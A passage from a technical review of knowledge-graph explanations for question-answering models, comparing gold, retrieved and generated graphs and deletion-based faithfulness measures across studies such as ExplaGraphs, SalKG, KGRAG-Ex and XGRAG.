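| GPT-4, two examples | 95.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4, six examples and a list of relations | 95.0 | 27.9 | 13.8 |

Reinforcement learning increased the number of semantically correct graphs from 140 to 193, but the number of correct stance predictions only from 365 to 366. This is good evidence that we can learn little about how a model reached its answer from the quality of a graph it wrote afterward.

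In an extreme case, GPT-4, given two examples, chose the right stance for 381 pairs but wrote a valid graph for only 26 of them, so it didn't need a valid graph to answer. Strict formatting rules partly explain the low score, since adding a list of the permitted relations tripled the share of valid graphs to 19.6%. GPT-4 may well have been able to give sensible reasons in another form. On COPA-SSE, also with two examples, it answered every question correctly, but none of its graphs exactly matched the reference.

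FLAN-T5 generates its output from left to right and gives the stance before the graph, so the graph can't have influenced the stance. The model could have used similar facts internally before it answered, but the graph alone is not evidence that it did.

Han and colleagues also asked two assessors to rank the gold graph and the two FLAN-T5 graphs for 100 pairs, without saying which was which. The gold graphs had an average rank of 1.94, the graphs from reinforcement learning 1.98, and those from ordinary training 2.08. The assessors put the gold graph last in 75 of 200 rankings. Their agreement was slight (Cohen's kappa 0.18), so the small differences between the averages mean little. For the cosmetic surgery pair, the trained model generated a graph in which the surgery is dangerous, dangerous things should be banned, and the surgery is not worth the risk. Many readers would probably find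 this clearer than the gold graph.

### Gold graphs as input to GraphRAG systems

Since 2024, researchers have also used ExplaGraphs for the reverse of its original task. In *G-Retriever*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) included it in a benchmark for answering questions about graphs. The model receives the belief, the argument and the gold graph, and predicts the stance. Because the graphs fit in a prompt, He and colleagues skip retrieval and supply the whole graph. They say that returning the retrieved subgraph makes their system more explainable, but on ExplaGraphs that subgraph would be the graph a person wrote to justify the right answer.

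The labels for the original test set are not public, so He and colleagues combined the training and development pairs and split them again. Scores on the new test set are therefore not strictly comparable with those from 2021. With the gold graph in its prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 56.5% before any training on the task, slightly below the 58.8% from always choosing the more common stance. So a graph that reveals the label is not enough if the model hasn't been trained to use it. G-Retriever scored 85.2%, and 87.1% when He and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model.

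*Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 87.0% for TaoNa-A, a 2025 system, and 91.8% for its own system, TalenT. *Topology of Reasoning* (2026) reports a 5.12% improvement over the best earlier system it tested. TalenT uses a language model to list the useful nodes, and the list can include concepts that were never in the graph. A display of TalenT's "retrieved" nodes could therefore include some that came from the model's parametric knowledge.

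These scores look less impressive when compared with the scores of models that had no gold graph. RoBERTa scored 87.2% from the belief and argument alone in 2021, FLAN-T5-XXL scored 91.7% in 2023, and GPT-4 scored 95.7%. The test pairs and language models differ, but the comparison suggests that most of these questions don't require a graph. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system reasons through a graph.

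Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, tested which parts of G-Retriever's input matter. G-Retriever supplies the same graph twice, once as text and once as a graph token. The token is a vector that a graph encoder computes and places in the language model's input as if it were a word. Di Francesco and colleagues changed each in turn:

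| Input | Accuracy on ExplaGraphs (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text and graph token | 85.56 |
| Average graph token for the training set | 85.38 |
| Graph token from another example | 84.30 |
| Graph token recomputed from another graph | 84.48 |
| Constant token, learned without any graph | 85.56 |
| Graph text removed | 66.43 |

The graph tokens were almost identical for different graphs. Replacing one with another had no clear effect, and a constant token worked equally well. But replacing the token with zeros lowered scores by at least 59 points on each of the study's three benchmarks, so the model needed some token in that position. The token evidently served as a general instruction learned in training and carried almost no information about the particular graph.

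The 19-point loss without the graph text shows that the text influences the answers. But as with the corrupted graphs that Raman and colleagues tested, part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input. RoBERTa's results suggest that a model trained without graphs would score well above 66%. The text also reveals the label, so the model may have looked up the stance there instead of reasoning from the facts.

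Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller language model, was the one exception to the finding about tokens. Using a token from the wrong graph lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points even though the tokens were nearly identical, so small differences between tokens can matter in some models.

Di Francesco and colleagues then changed the training so that different graphs produced clearly different tokens. They used a simple statistical model to match each new token to its graph. The correct graph had a median rank of 41 among the candidates, compared with 139 for a constant token, so the tokens contained information about their graphs. But when they gave Llama-2-7B a token from the wrong graph, its accuracy still didn't clearly change, even with the graph text removed.

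## How retrieved subgraphs compare with human-written ones

Gold graphs reveal the answer, but they also record which facts people consider good reasons. A retrieval program that found similar facts would at least produce plausible explanations. Two studies from 2023 suggest that retrieval usually finds the right topic but often misses the facts that connect a question to its answer.

### Three ways of building a graph

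Wold and colleagues tested three methods on the debate pairs in ExplaGraphs and the cause-and-effect questions in COPA-SSE. The simplest, exact matching, splits a text at its spaces, looks for words that name ConceptNet nodes, and finds the shortest paths between the matched words in the belief and those in the argument. Enhanced matching uses KagNet's matching procedure, with paths of up to three steps.

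Both methods return many irrelevant paths. To choose among them, Wold and colleagues write each path out as text and use a sentence encoder to turn it and the original text into vectors. They keep the path whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the original text's. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The third method is a path generator, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on paths from ConceptNet. Given two concepts, it writes a path between them that may include facts GPT-2 learned from ordinary text but ConceptNet lacks. Wold and colleagues used it to connect the first and last concepts that enhanced matching had found. They also used it to connect the first and last concepts of the gold graph, to see how much a good choice of endpoints would help.

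The matching methods needed a different setup for COPA-SSE because each question has two options. One question has the premise "The bodybuilder lifted weights" and the options "The gym closed" and "Her muscles became fatigued". The methods collect one set of concepts from the premise and the first option, collect another from the premise and the second option, and look for paths between the two sets. They might connect "gym" to "muscle" through "exercise". Such a path would be on topic but would not help anyone decide which event followed the weightlifting. KagNet's retriever instead builds a separate subgraph for each candidate answer.

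### Errors and similarity

Wold and colleagues counted a triple as broken if its head or tail was missing, if more than one edge joined the two, or if the search had found nothing. They also measured how similar each graph was to the original text. For COPA-SSE, the gold graph is the one that Brassard and colleagues' workers rated highest.

| Graph | Broken triples, ExplaGraphs (%) | Broken triples, COPA-SSE (%) | Similarity, ExplaGraphs | Similarity, COPA-SSE |
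|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 2 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Enhanced matching | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Path generator | 21 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Path generator, gold endpoints | 15 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Gold graph | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The two matching methods have the lowest similarity scores, even though Wold and colleagues used the same measure to choose their paths. The search evidently found no paths that scored higher. The matched graphs contain about three triples each and the generated graphs fewer than two, while the gold graphs average 4.2 for ExplaGraphs and 2.1 for COPA-SSE.

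A graph without broken triples can still be useless. For one COPA-SSE question, the premise is "The women met for coffee", and the options are that the cafe reopened in a new location and that the women wanted to catch up with each other. A diagram in the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Matching From Unstructured and Structured Data (MATCHING 2023)* (2023) shows the graph that both matching methods returned:

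- (women, distinct from, man)
- (man, has context, computing)
- (catch, has context, computing)

Each triple is defensible, since "man" is a command that displays manual pages and "catch" is a programming term for handling errors. The path ends at a word from the right option, but it has nothing to do with why people meet for coffee.

### Accuracy with each kind of graph

Wold and colleagues then added each graph to the input of a BERT-base classifier as plain text, such as "masking tape used for hide scar, masking tape is a makeup". They trained a separate classifier for each kind of graph, ran every experiment with ten random seeds and removed outliers. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation.

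| Graph | ExplaGraphs | COPA-SSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.67 ± 3.36 | 67.05 ± 2.07 |
| Exact matching | 66.46 ± 8.48 | 51.20 ± 2.08 |
| Enhanced matching | 70.03 ± 2.71 | 53.33 ± 1.80 |
| Path generator | 73.55 ± 1.66 | 56.20 ± 8.39 |
| Path generator, gold endpoints | 70.57 ± 3.27 | 85.86 ± 0.75 |
| Gold graph | 80.28 ± 2.31 | 96.60 ± 0.28 |

On ExplaGraphs, enhanced matching improves accuracy by 0.36 points over using no graph, or one more right answer among about 276 test pairs. The path generator gains almost four points, but the results vary so much between runs that Wold and colleagues see little benefit. Giving the generator endpoints from the gold graph makes its paths more similar to the text and produces fewer broken triples, but accuracy is three points lower.

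Wold and colleagues describe the results of both matching methods as within the standard deviation of the runs without a graph. This is true for ExplaGraphs, but on COPA-SSE accuracy falls by 14 to 16 points, almost to the 50% expected from guessing, so the added text clearly influences the classifier's predictions. Each classifier had trained on the same kind of graph it was tested with, so unfamiliar input can't explain the fall, though it could when researchers corrupt the graph given to a frozen model. Wold and colleagues suggest that irrelevant triples make the data harder to fit. They also used the same training settings for every kind of graph, which may not have suited the noisy ones.

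The gold endpoints raise the path generator's accuracy on COPA-SSE from 56.2% to 85.9%, although the similarity score rises only from 0.45 to 0.46. Wold and colleagues think that annotators probably copied phrases from the premise and the correct option into their graphs. The generated paths are so short that they consist mostly of the two endpoints, so the classifier can choose the option that shares words with the graph.

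The text about masking tape shows how this could work. It belongs to a question about whether a man ashamed of a scar hid it with makeup or explained it to strangers. Masking tape is not makeup, and the graph is a poor account of anyone's reasons, but only one option contains the word "makeup". A nonsensical graph could therefore lead to the right answer as reliably as a sensible one.

ExplaGraphs has no such shortcut, as the classifier has to label a whole pair as "support" or "counter". That would explain why gold endpoints don't help on ExplaGraphs and why complete gold graphs add only 11 points, compared with 30 on COPA-SSE.

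Wold and colleagues explain the failure of the matching methods mainly by ConceptNet's lack of the knowledge these tasks require. If they are right, no retrieval program could have done much better. But the two matching methods start from the words of the text, so they may also miss useful facts that ConceptNet contains under other names.

### Weighting triples by similarity to the argument

Plenz, Opitz and colleagues (2023) compare meanings rather than words from the start in *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks*. Their program writes every triple in the knowledge graph as a short sentence, such as "produce is in market", and encodes it as a vector. It measures the cosine similarity of each triple to an argument's premise, to its conclusion and to both together. It uses the concepts in the triples most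 similar to the premise or the conclusion as the endpoints for the search.

The program connects these concepts by the shortest paths, but it measures length by relevance as well as by the number of steps. If $s$ is a triple's similarity to the whole argument, its edge has the weight

$$w = \frac{1 - s}{2}.$$

As similarity rises from −1 to 1, the weight falls from 1 to 0. The path-finding algorithm requires weights that are never negative, and this range meets that requirement. The program chooses the path with the smallest total weight.

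In one of Plenz and colleagues' examples, the premise is that a person dissatisfied with her body is unhappy, and the conclusion is that plastic surgery helps patients lead happy lives. Their graph contains a path from plastic surgery through looking better to happiness. The other two paths below and all the similarities are invented.

| Path from "plastic surgery" to "happiness" | Similarities | Weights | Total |
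|---|---|---|---|
| Through "looking better" | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Through "hospital" | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Direct RelatedTo edge | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An ordinary shortest-path search would treat the first two paths as equally good because both have two steps. The weights favour the one through "looking better", which gives an actual reason. But the direct edge beats both, although it says only that surgery and happiness are somehow related. For a path of $n$ edges, the total is

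$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = \frac{n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i}{2},$$

so every additional edge makes a path longer unless its similarity is a perfect 1. The method can therefore drop a relevant chain of facts in favour of a vague shortcut. More than half of ConceptNet's triples use RelatedTo, and Plenz and colleagues removed them all for some experiments to make the paths more explicit.

Finally, the program merges the paths into one graph. It can then prune the graph by deleting the concepts least similar to the argument, except for the endpoints and any concept whose removal would split the graph.

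### Scores against gold graphs

Plenz and colleagues compared their graphs with the gold graphs for the 398 ExplaGraphs development pairs. Precision is the share of retrieved items that occur in the gold graph, and recall is the share of the gold graph's items that the program retrieved. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

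If a program retrieves three triples and one of them is among the four in the gold graph, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4 and F1 is about 0.29, or 29 on a scale of 100. Plenz and colleagues calculated F1 separately for concepts and for whole triples. The best supervised generator in the comparison is T5 with contrastive learning.

| Method | Concept F1 | Triple F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted retrieval | 42.7 | 22.1 |
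| Saha and colleagues' structured generator | 42.9 | 1.2 |
| T5 with contrastive learning | 49.3 | 4.9 |

The generator picks slightly better concepts, but the retrieval program matches more than four times as many triples by this measure. Plenz and colleagues conclude that the generators tend to find the right concepts but struggle to connect them meaningfully.

However, this comparison favours retrieval. Plenz and colleagues retrieved from a new knowledge graph of 11,437 triples instead of ConceptNet. They built it by merging all the gold graphs from the training and development pairs, so every gold triple was available in exactly the right words. A generator has to produce those words itself and gets no credit for stating the same fact differently. On a looser score that allows for similar wording, the contrastive generator gets 77.0 and retrieval gets 66.9, although this score also rewards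 the right graph structure, which the generators had learned from gold graphs.

Even with these advantages, retrieval missed most of the connecting facts, with 28.6% precision and 19.8% recall for triples. The edge weights contributed little. When Plenz and colleagues ignored them and chose one of the shortest paths at random, triple F1 after pruning was 22.2, slightly higher than with the weights. Pruning also uses similarity to the argument, so it may have removed most of the irrelevant concepts that the unweighted search included.

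Retrieval from ConceptNet itself produced far lower scores, at most 17.3 for concepts and 0.27 for triples. Only 35% of the concepts and fewer than 1% of the triples in the gold graphs occur in ConceptNet. This low overlap is consistent with Wold and colleagues' suspicion that ConceptNet is a poor match for the task. But people wrote the concepts in their own words, so a missing triple doesn't prove that ConceptNet lacks the underlying knowledge.

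### How people judged graphs from ConceptNet

Because exact matching is strict, Plenz and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge graphs retrieved from ConceptNet. The annotators examined 199 pairs in which the argument supports the belief, and agreed that 115 were plausible and relied on an unstated connection. They wrote down that connection before assessing the graph, so the graph was less likely to influence their interpretation, though they could still accept another valid one.

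| Judgement | Both annotators (%) | At least one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph shows the whole connection | 29.6 | 59.1 |
| Graph shows at least part of it | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Triple is on topic | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Triple expresses part of the connection | 39.4 | 73.9 |

The last two rows are averages over the graphs. Nearly all the triples are on topic, but the annotators agreed that a triple was a connecting fact in fewer than half of cases, and that a graph was a complete explanation in fewer than a third. The graphs also contain about ten triples each, more than twice as many as the ExplaGraphs gold graphs. This makes it easier to include the right facts, but the reader has to pick them out.

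These results are still much better than one would expect from the triple F1 of 0.27. ConceptNet evidently contains some useful knowledge for these arguments, so its gaps can't fully explain why the matching methods failed in Wold and colleagues' experiment. But the gaps are serious for some topics: of the 22 arguments about police entrapment, 18 received identical graphs. Ambiguous concepts caused other errors, including a path from "river bank" through "bank" to "keeping money safe". A few triples contradicted the argument they were supposed to explain. For example, a graph for an argument in favour of human cloning included a triple that described it as unethical.

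### Whether better graphs improve predictions

Overlap with a gold graph measures only how well the facts support an answer. Plenz and colleagues could calculate their F1 scores without running any classifier, so the scores can't show whether a fact influenced a prediction. A system could retrieve the gold graph exactly and then make its prediction without using it. Low overlap also doesn't mean an explanation is bad, since there may be several good reasons for the same answer. Han and colleagues' assessors often ranked generated graphs above gold ones.

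Plenz and colleagues tested whether their graphs help a classifier with a different task, deciding whether a conclusion is valid, meaning that the premise justifies it, and whether it is novel, meaning that it adds relevant content. The classifier received 15 numbers describing the graph and four describing the text. Its F1 for both decisions together was 43.9, close to the 45.2 of a system that used GPT-3. Removing the graph's numbers lowered the score by 11.7 points. Keeping them but building the graph from unweighted paths lowered it by 3.3 or 6.5 points, depending on whether the program kept all the shortest paths between two concepts or chose one at random.

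Here a better graph did improve the predictions, so the classifier must have used it. But the 15 numbers measure only the graph's size, its density and the distance between premise and conclusion. Plenz and colleagues describe the graphs as "traceable and hence interpretable", and a user can trace each triple back to ConceptNet, but the classifier never receives the triples. As with the Graph Soft Counter, an accurate explanation of a prediction would refer to counts and distances rather than facts about surgery and happiness.

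If a better graph does not raise accuracy, we might suspect that the classifier isn't using the facts. Wold and colleagues' ExplaGraphs results fit this suspicion because paths between gold endpoints were more relevant than the other generated paths but did not lead to more right answers. A ceiling effect is unlikely here, since BERT got 30% of the pairs wrong without a graph. It is more plausible for stronger models. GPT-4 gets nearly all the ExplaGraphs stances right without a gold graph, so even a perfect graph could add only a few points. GPT-4 might use the graph on many questions it would have answered correctly anyway, and its accuracy would hardly change.

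The classifier may also combine the text and the graph badly. Wold and colleagues wrote their graphs as plain text and discarded the direction of the edges, so a cause and its effect could change places. They expected a more complex method, such as a graph neural network, to rank the different kinds of graph in the same order, but did not test this. *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* (2023) argues that in many systems that use graph neural networks, the graph encoder behaves differently from the whole model and has limited influence on its predictions. It also points out that models that give the same correct answer can yield inconsistent explanations.

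If the system integrates the retrieved facts poorly, a better-designed classifier might still find them useful, so a developer would have good reason to keep the retriever and change how the system combines its inputs. But showing the subgraph would still mislead a user who wants to know why the current system gave its answer.

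## Removing nodes and edges to find what changed one answer

To explain a particular answer, a researcher can remove nodes or edges from the subgraph for that question, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. This can show which fact made the difference, which researchers can't learn from average accuracy or from corrupting the whole graph.

### Leave-one-out importance, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

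Let $p(G)$ be the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer when it receives the question and the subgraph $G$. The leave-one-out importance of a node, edge or path $u$ is the amount by which this probability falls without $u$:

$$\phi(u) = p(G) - p(G \setminus u).$$

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations with several parts. Their benchmark concerns models that highlight words in a text, but the formulas also work for a subgraph. If $R$ is the part of the subgraph on display, then

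$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = p(G) - p(G \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = p(G) - p(R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when $R$, the supposed reasons for its answer, is removed from the graph, so a high value is good. A negative value means the model became more confident without $R$. Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses when only $R$ is kept, so a value near zero is good, despite the name.

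These measures can show that an attention display is misleading. The simplified classifier described earlier gave 90% of its attention to (produce, AtLocation, market), but removing that triple lowers the probability of "market" only from 95.30% to 95.26%, so the triple's comprehensiveness is 0.0004. Its sufficiency is close to zero, the ideal score, but an empty graph also scores close to zero because the question's text stays in the input and is enough for the answer. A subgraph's sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without $p(\varnothing)$, the probability with no graph.

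Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into their measure for text, which becomes the following for a subgraph:

$$\text{retention}(R) = \frac{p(R) - p(\varnothing)}{p(G) - p(\varnothing)}.$$

In their example, a model assigns "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain and 0.50 for an empty text, so the two words retain $0.22/0.28 \approx 79\%$ of the full text's increase over the empty text. The ratio becomes unstable when the graph barely affects the prediction, because the denominator is close to zero.

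If an explanation ranks parts instead of selecting them, the evaluator has to decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and compare them with the results for a random ranking. In one of their datasets, people highlighted the important words in CommonsenseQA questions. On this dataset, ranking words by attention gave a comprehensiveness of 0.080, barely above the 0.072 for a random ranking. LIME, which estimates importance from the model's predictions on many altered versions of the text, scored 0.223.

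Some models return only an answer, without a probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses versions of both measures that record only whether the answer changed.

### Two paths that can replace each other

Leave-one-out importance can miss facts that matter. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points to a candidate answer's score if at least one path connects that answer to the question, and further paths add nothing. For the merchant question, "market" has a text score of 1 and two paths, one directly from "produce" and one through "food". The rival answer "office" has a text score of 2 and no path.

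| Paths left | Score for "market" | Score for "office" | Probability of "market" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 2 | 73.1% |
| Direct path only | 3 | 2 | 73.1% |
| Path through "food" only | 3 | 2 | 73.1% |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 26.9% |

Removing either path alone doesn't change the answer, so each has a leave-one-out importance of zero. But removing both changes the answer to "office". A user who saw only the leave-one-out scores would conclude that the graph was irrelevant, although it determined the answer.

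The direct path alone has a perfect sufficiency of zero but also a comprehensiveness of zero. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, treats sufficient but unnecessary evidence as a sign of post-rationalisation, or citing evidence that fits an answer the model reached without it. In the merchant example, the same pattern arises without post-rationalisation, because either path was enough for the model and the display happened to show only one.

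Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who analyze self-explaining graph networks, distinguish the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction, which shows one way to reach it, from a faithful explanation, which shows all the possible causes. They measure faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. By that measure, the direct path alone is a completely unfaithful explanation, and the two paths together are a much better one.

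Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead assign credit by averaging the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added. Here, whichever path is added first raises the probability by 46.2 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 23.1 points. The drawback is that many combinations of parts must be tested. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step of its method also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question often overlap.

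*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of the computation. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, and a program then calculates exact Shapley values from the ratings. When sources overlap, the more relevant one gets more credit. But the method never checks what the model would have written without a source, so the ratings measure how well a source supports the answer rather than how much it influenced the answer.

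### SalKG and the question of which facts help

Chan and colleagues used deletion to improve knowledge-enhanced classifiers. Their method, SalKG, calculates a coarse score for the whole subgraph and fine scores for its nodes or paths. The coarse score compares a classifier that uses the graph with another that uses only the text:

$$s_{\text{coarse}} = \begin{cases} p_{\text{graph}} - p_{\text{text}} & \text{for the correct answer,} \\ p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{graph}} & \text{for a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

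The coarse score is positive if the graph raises the probability of the correct answer or lowers that of a wrong one. The fine score of a node or path $u$ is its leave-one-out importance $\phi(u)$ for the correct answer and $-\phi(u)$ for a wrong one, where $\phi$ now refers to the probability of the candidate being scored. Chan and colleagues also tried a version that estimates $\phi$ from gradients. They then turn the scores into yes-or-no labels, counting the graph as useful if its coarse score exceeds 0.01 and a node or path as useful if its fine score ranks in the top 10%. In their illustration for the merchant question, "market", "produce" and "merchant" are useful, while "trading", "store" and "shop" are not.

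The two classifiers behind the coarse score were trained separately, so part of the difference between them may have nothing to do with the graph. Chan and colleagues also tried replacing the graph vector with zeros in a single classifier, which is closer to a true deletion test. Training on the resulting labels gave lower accuracy, so they kept the comparison of two classifiers, which is a sensible choice for improving a system but worse for explaining it.

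To find out how much these labels could help, they built "oracle" models that receive the labels at test time. The table gives test accuracy (%) for models that use RoBERTa as the text encoder and leave-one-out fine scores.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.59 | 68.40 |
| Text and graph | 73.33 | 70.20 |
| Oracle with coarse labels | 81.39 | 79.00 |
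| Oracle with fine labels | 87.99 | 61.40 |
| Oracle with both | 98.63 | 80.60 |

Calculating the labels requires the correct answer, so the oracle has indirect access to it. The rise from 73.33% to 98.63% therefore does not prove that the graph contains nearly all the answers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as upper bounds.

A simplified example shows how strong the help is. Suppose the correct answer is "market" and both classifiers get it wrong:

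| | "market" | "office" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With graph | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Text only | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Coarse oracle | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The oracle takes the higher of the two classifiers' scores for the correct answer and the lower for each wrong one. It therefore chooses "market", although neither classifier did. Combining any two classifiers that make different mistakes would help in the same way, even if neither used a graph. The fine labels leak the answer too, because they mark facts that raise the correct candidate's score and facts that lower a wrong candidate's score.

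### Small gains when the scores are only training targets

In the practical version of SalKG, the classifier never receives the labels for test questions. It learns to predict them from the training questions, and uses its predictions to decide how much weight to give the graph and its parts. These are the average test accuracies in per cent, again with RoBERTa:

| Training targets | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, RN | OpenBookQA, PathGen |
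|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.14 | 71.37 | 68.40 |
| Coarse | 73.64 | 73.11 | 70.02 |
| Fine | 70.00 | 71.64 | 51.51 |
| Both | 73.37 | 74.13 | 69.80 |
| Random fine labels | 73.09 | 69.08 | 55.13 |

The largest gain that Chan and colleagues report on CommonsenseQA is 2.76 points, for RN. On the official test, a version with a different text encoder scored 75.9%, compared with 75.6% for an earlier system without SalKG. Without access to the correct answers, the model loses nearly all of the oracle's advantage.

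Fine labels alone usually lower accuracy, and for PathGen, another path-based classifier, they lower it by almost 17 points. Chan and colleagues think this is because the labels always mark some part of the graph as useful, even for questions where none of it helps, so the model learns to rely on irrelevant facts. The coarse and combined versions of SalKG beat random labels, but in two of the three columns above, random fine labels did better than real ones, which contradicts the paper's claim that SalKG beats random labels in every setting. In those two cases, the classifier evidently learned nothing from the ranking of individual facts that carried over to new questions.

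### Usefulness and cause

SalKG's scores measure whether a fact helps the model reach the correct answer, not whether it caused the answer the model gave. Chan and colleagues write that attention shows which features a model already used, while their scores indicate which ones it should use.

The difference is greatest when the model is wrong. Suppose it incorrectly answers "office" because of a path from "merchant" to "office". Removing the path would lower the probability of "office", so $\phi$ is positive. Because the answer is wrong, SalKG reverses the sign and ranks the path among the least useful facts, so a list of the most useful facts would omit the path that caused the mistake.

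To explain the actual output, a researcher should measure how much the probability of the answer the model gave changes, whether or not that answer was correct. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that a faithfulness test has to re-score the same quantity that the explanation is meant to explain. Measuring the model's own answer also removes the need to know the correct one, which is usually unavailable when someone wants an explanation.

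### KGRAG-Ex and medical questions

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applies deletion to a large language model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. A language model first extracts triples from medical articles to build a graph of 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges. For each question, the program finds the medical terms and the shortest paths between them in the graph. It rewrites the paths as short paragraphs and adds them to the model's context. It then removes one node, edge or whole triple at a time and checks whether the model selects a different option.

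One question asks how to classify the condition of a baby whose kidneys never formed, which left too little fluid in the womb (oligohydramnios) and caused the lungs to be underdeveloped (pulmonary hypoplasia). The retrieved path has two triples. In the first, pulmonary hypoplasia is a risk factor for persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn. The second links that hypertension to oligohydramnios through the relation "has risk factor".

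The model chose "an association". When the program removed the node for pulmonary hypertension, the answer changed to "a sequence". Removing the label "has risk factor" had the same effect, but removing the whole second triple did not change the answer. The system then told the user that persistent pulmonary hypertension was "the most important condition for answering the question".

That explanation is misleading. The correct answer is "a sequence", since doctors call this condition Potter sequence. Pulmonary hypertension therefore probably led the model to the wrong answer, rather than being a reason for the right one. A developer would find this very useful, but a user would probably take the message as a medical justification. An explanation should at least include what the answer changed to.

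It is also odd that removing a relation changed the answer while removing the triple that contains it did not. If the answer depended on the relation, removing the whole triple should have changed it too. Removing only the relation label leaves two medical terms with no stated connection, and this strange wording may have affected the answer more than the missing information did.

Balanos and colleagues compared removing triples, nodes and edges on questions from MedMCQA, which is based on medical entrance exams, and MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects. For each example, they determined which kind of removal changed the answer most often. On MedMCQA, this was triples in 57 of 128 cases, nodes in 41 and edges in 30. On MMLU, it was triples in 23 of 37 cases, edges in 8 and nodes in 6. Triples would be expected to lead, because removing one removes the most text. The counts don't show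 how often a removal left the answer unchanged.

The baseline is RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes words from retrieved text, here five tokens at a time. KGRAG-Ex needed about 20 calls to the language model per MMLU question, compared with 65 for RAG-Ex, and used about half as many tokens. But Balanos and colleagues compare the methods only on computation and do not score the explanations against any reference, so the experiments don't show whether KGRAG-Ex's explanations are as good as RAG-Ex's.

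### XGRAG and questions about stories

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, extend the method to answers in free text. Their system builds a knowledge graph from a story, retrieves a subgraph for each question and merges duplicate nodes such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson". The language model writes an answer $a_0$ from this subgraph. The program then removes one node or edge $u$ and has the model write another answer, $a_u$. The importance of $u$ is

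$$\text{importance}(u) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_u),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between vectors for the two answers. Finally, the program divides every score by the highest one for that question.

The division causes the same problem as softmax attention. If the largest change is 0.002, the node that caused it still gets a score of 1, and another with a change of 0.001 gets 0.5. A user can't tell from these scores whether the graph had much influence.

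Li and colleagues tested five small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on selected material from NarrativeQA, FairyTaleQA and TriviaQA. The table compares XGRAG with RAG-Ex. F1 measures how well each method separates important parts from unimportant ones. Mean reciprocal rank depends on how high a method ranks the single most important part. The last column shows precision among the top 10%.

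| Method | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank | Precision in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex, removing words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RAG-Ex, removing sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| XGRAG, removing nodes | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| XGRAG, removing edges | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues' headline improvement of 14.81% is the increase in F1 from 0.54 to 0.62. They also say that XGRAG is better on every measure at both levels of detail, but removing edges gave lower precision in the top 10% than removing sentences did.

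The main difficulty with these scores is that Li and colleagues count a node or edge as truly important if its text resembles the model's own answer. When asked what Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle set off to do, the model answers that they set off to wash clothes, so the node "Clothes" counts as important. It would still count if the model had learned the story in training and had not used the graph. A fact that changed the answer without resembling it would count as unimportant, and XGRAG would score lower for finding it.

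The F1 score therefore measures agreement between influence and topical similarity, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Li and colleagues say the reference approximates human intuition about relevance and acknowledge it may introduce bias. They propose human ratings and language-model judges as improvements, but people can't observe what influenced the model either.

As further support, they report that important nodes tend to have many connections. But removing a node also removes all its edges, so more information is lost when the node is well connected. The correlation would probably appear even if the model did not use the graph's structure.

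Several other results come from one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". With the model LLaVA-7B, F1 was 0.71 for removing nodes and 0.32 for removing edges. When duplicates weren't merged, F1 for removing nodes fell to 0.41. The drop fits the example of redundant paths, since removing "Watson" should have little effect if "Dr. Watson" remains. With other models, F1 for removing nodes was as low as 0.44.

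### Inputs unlike the training data

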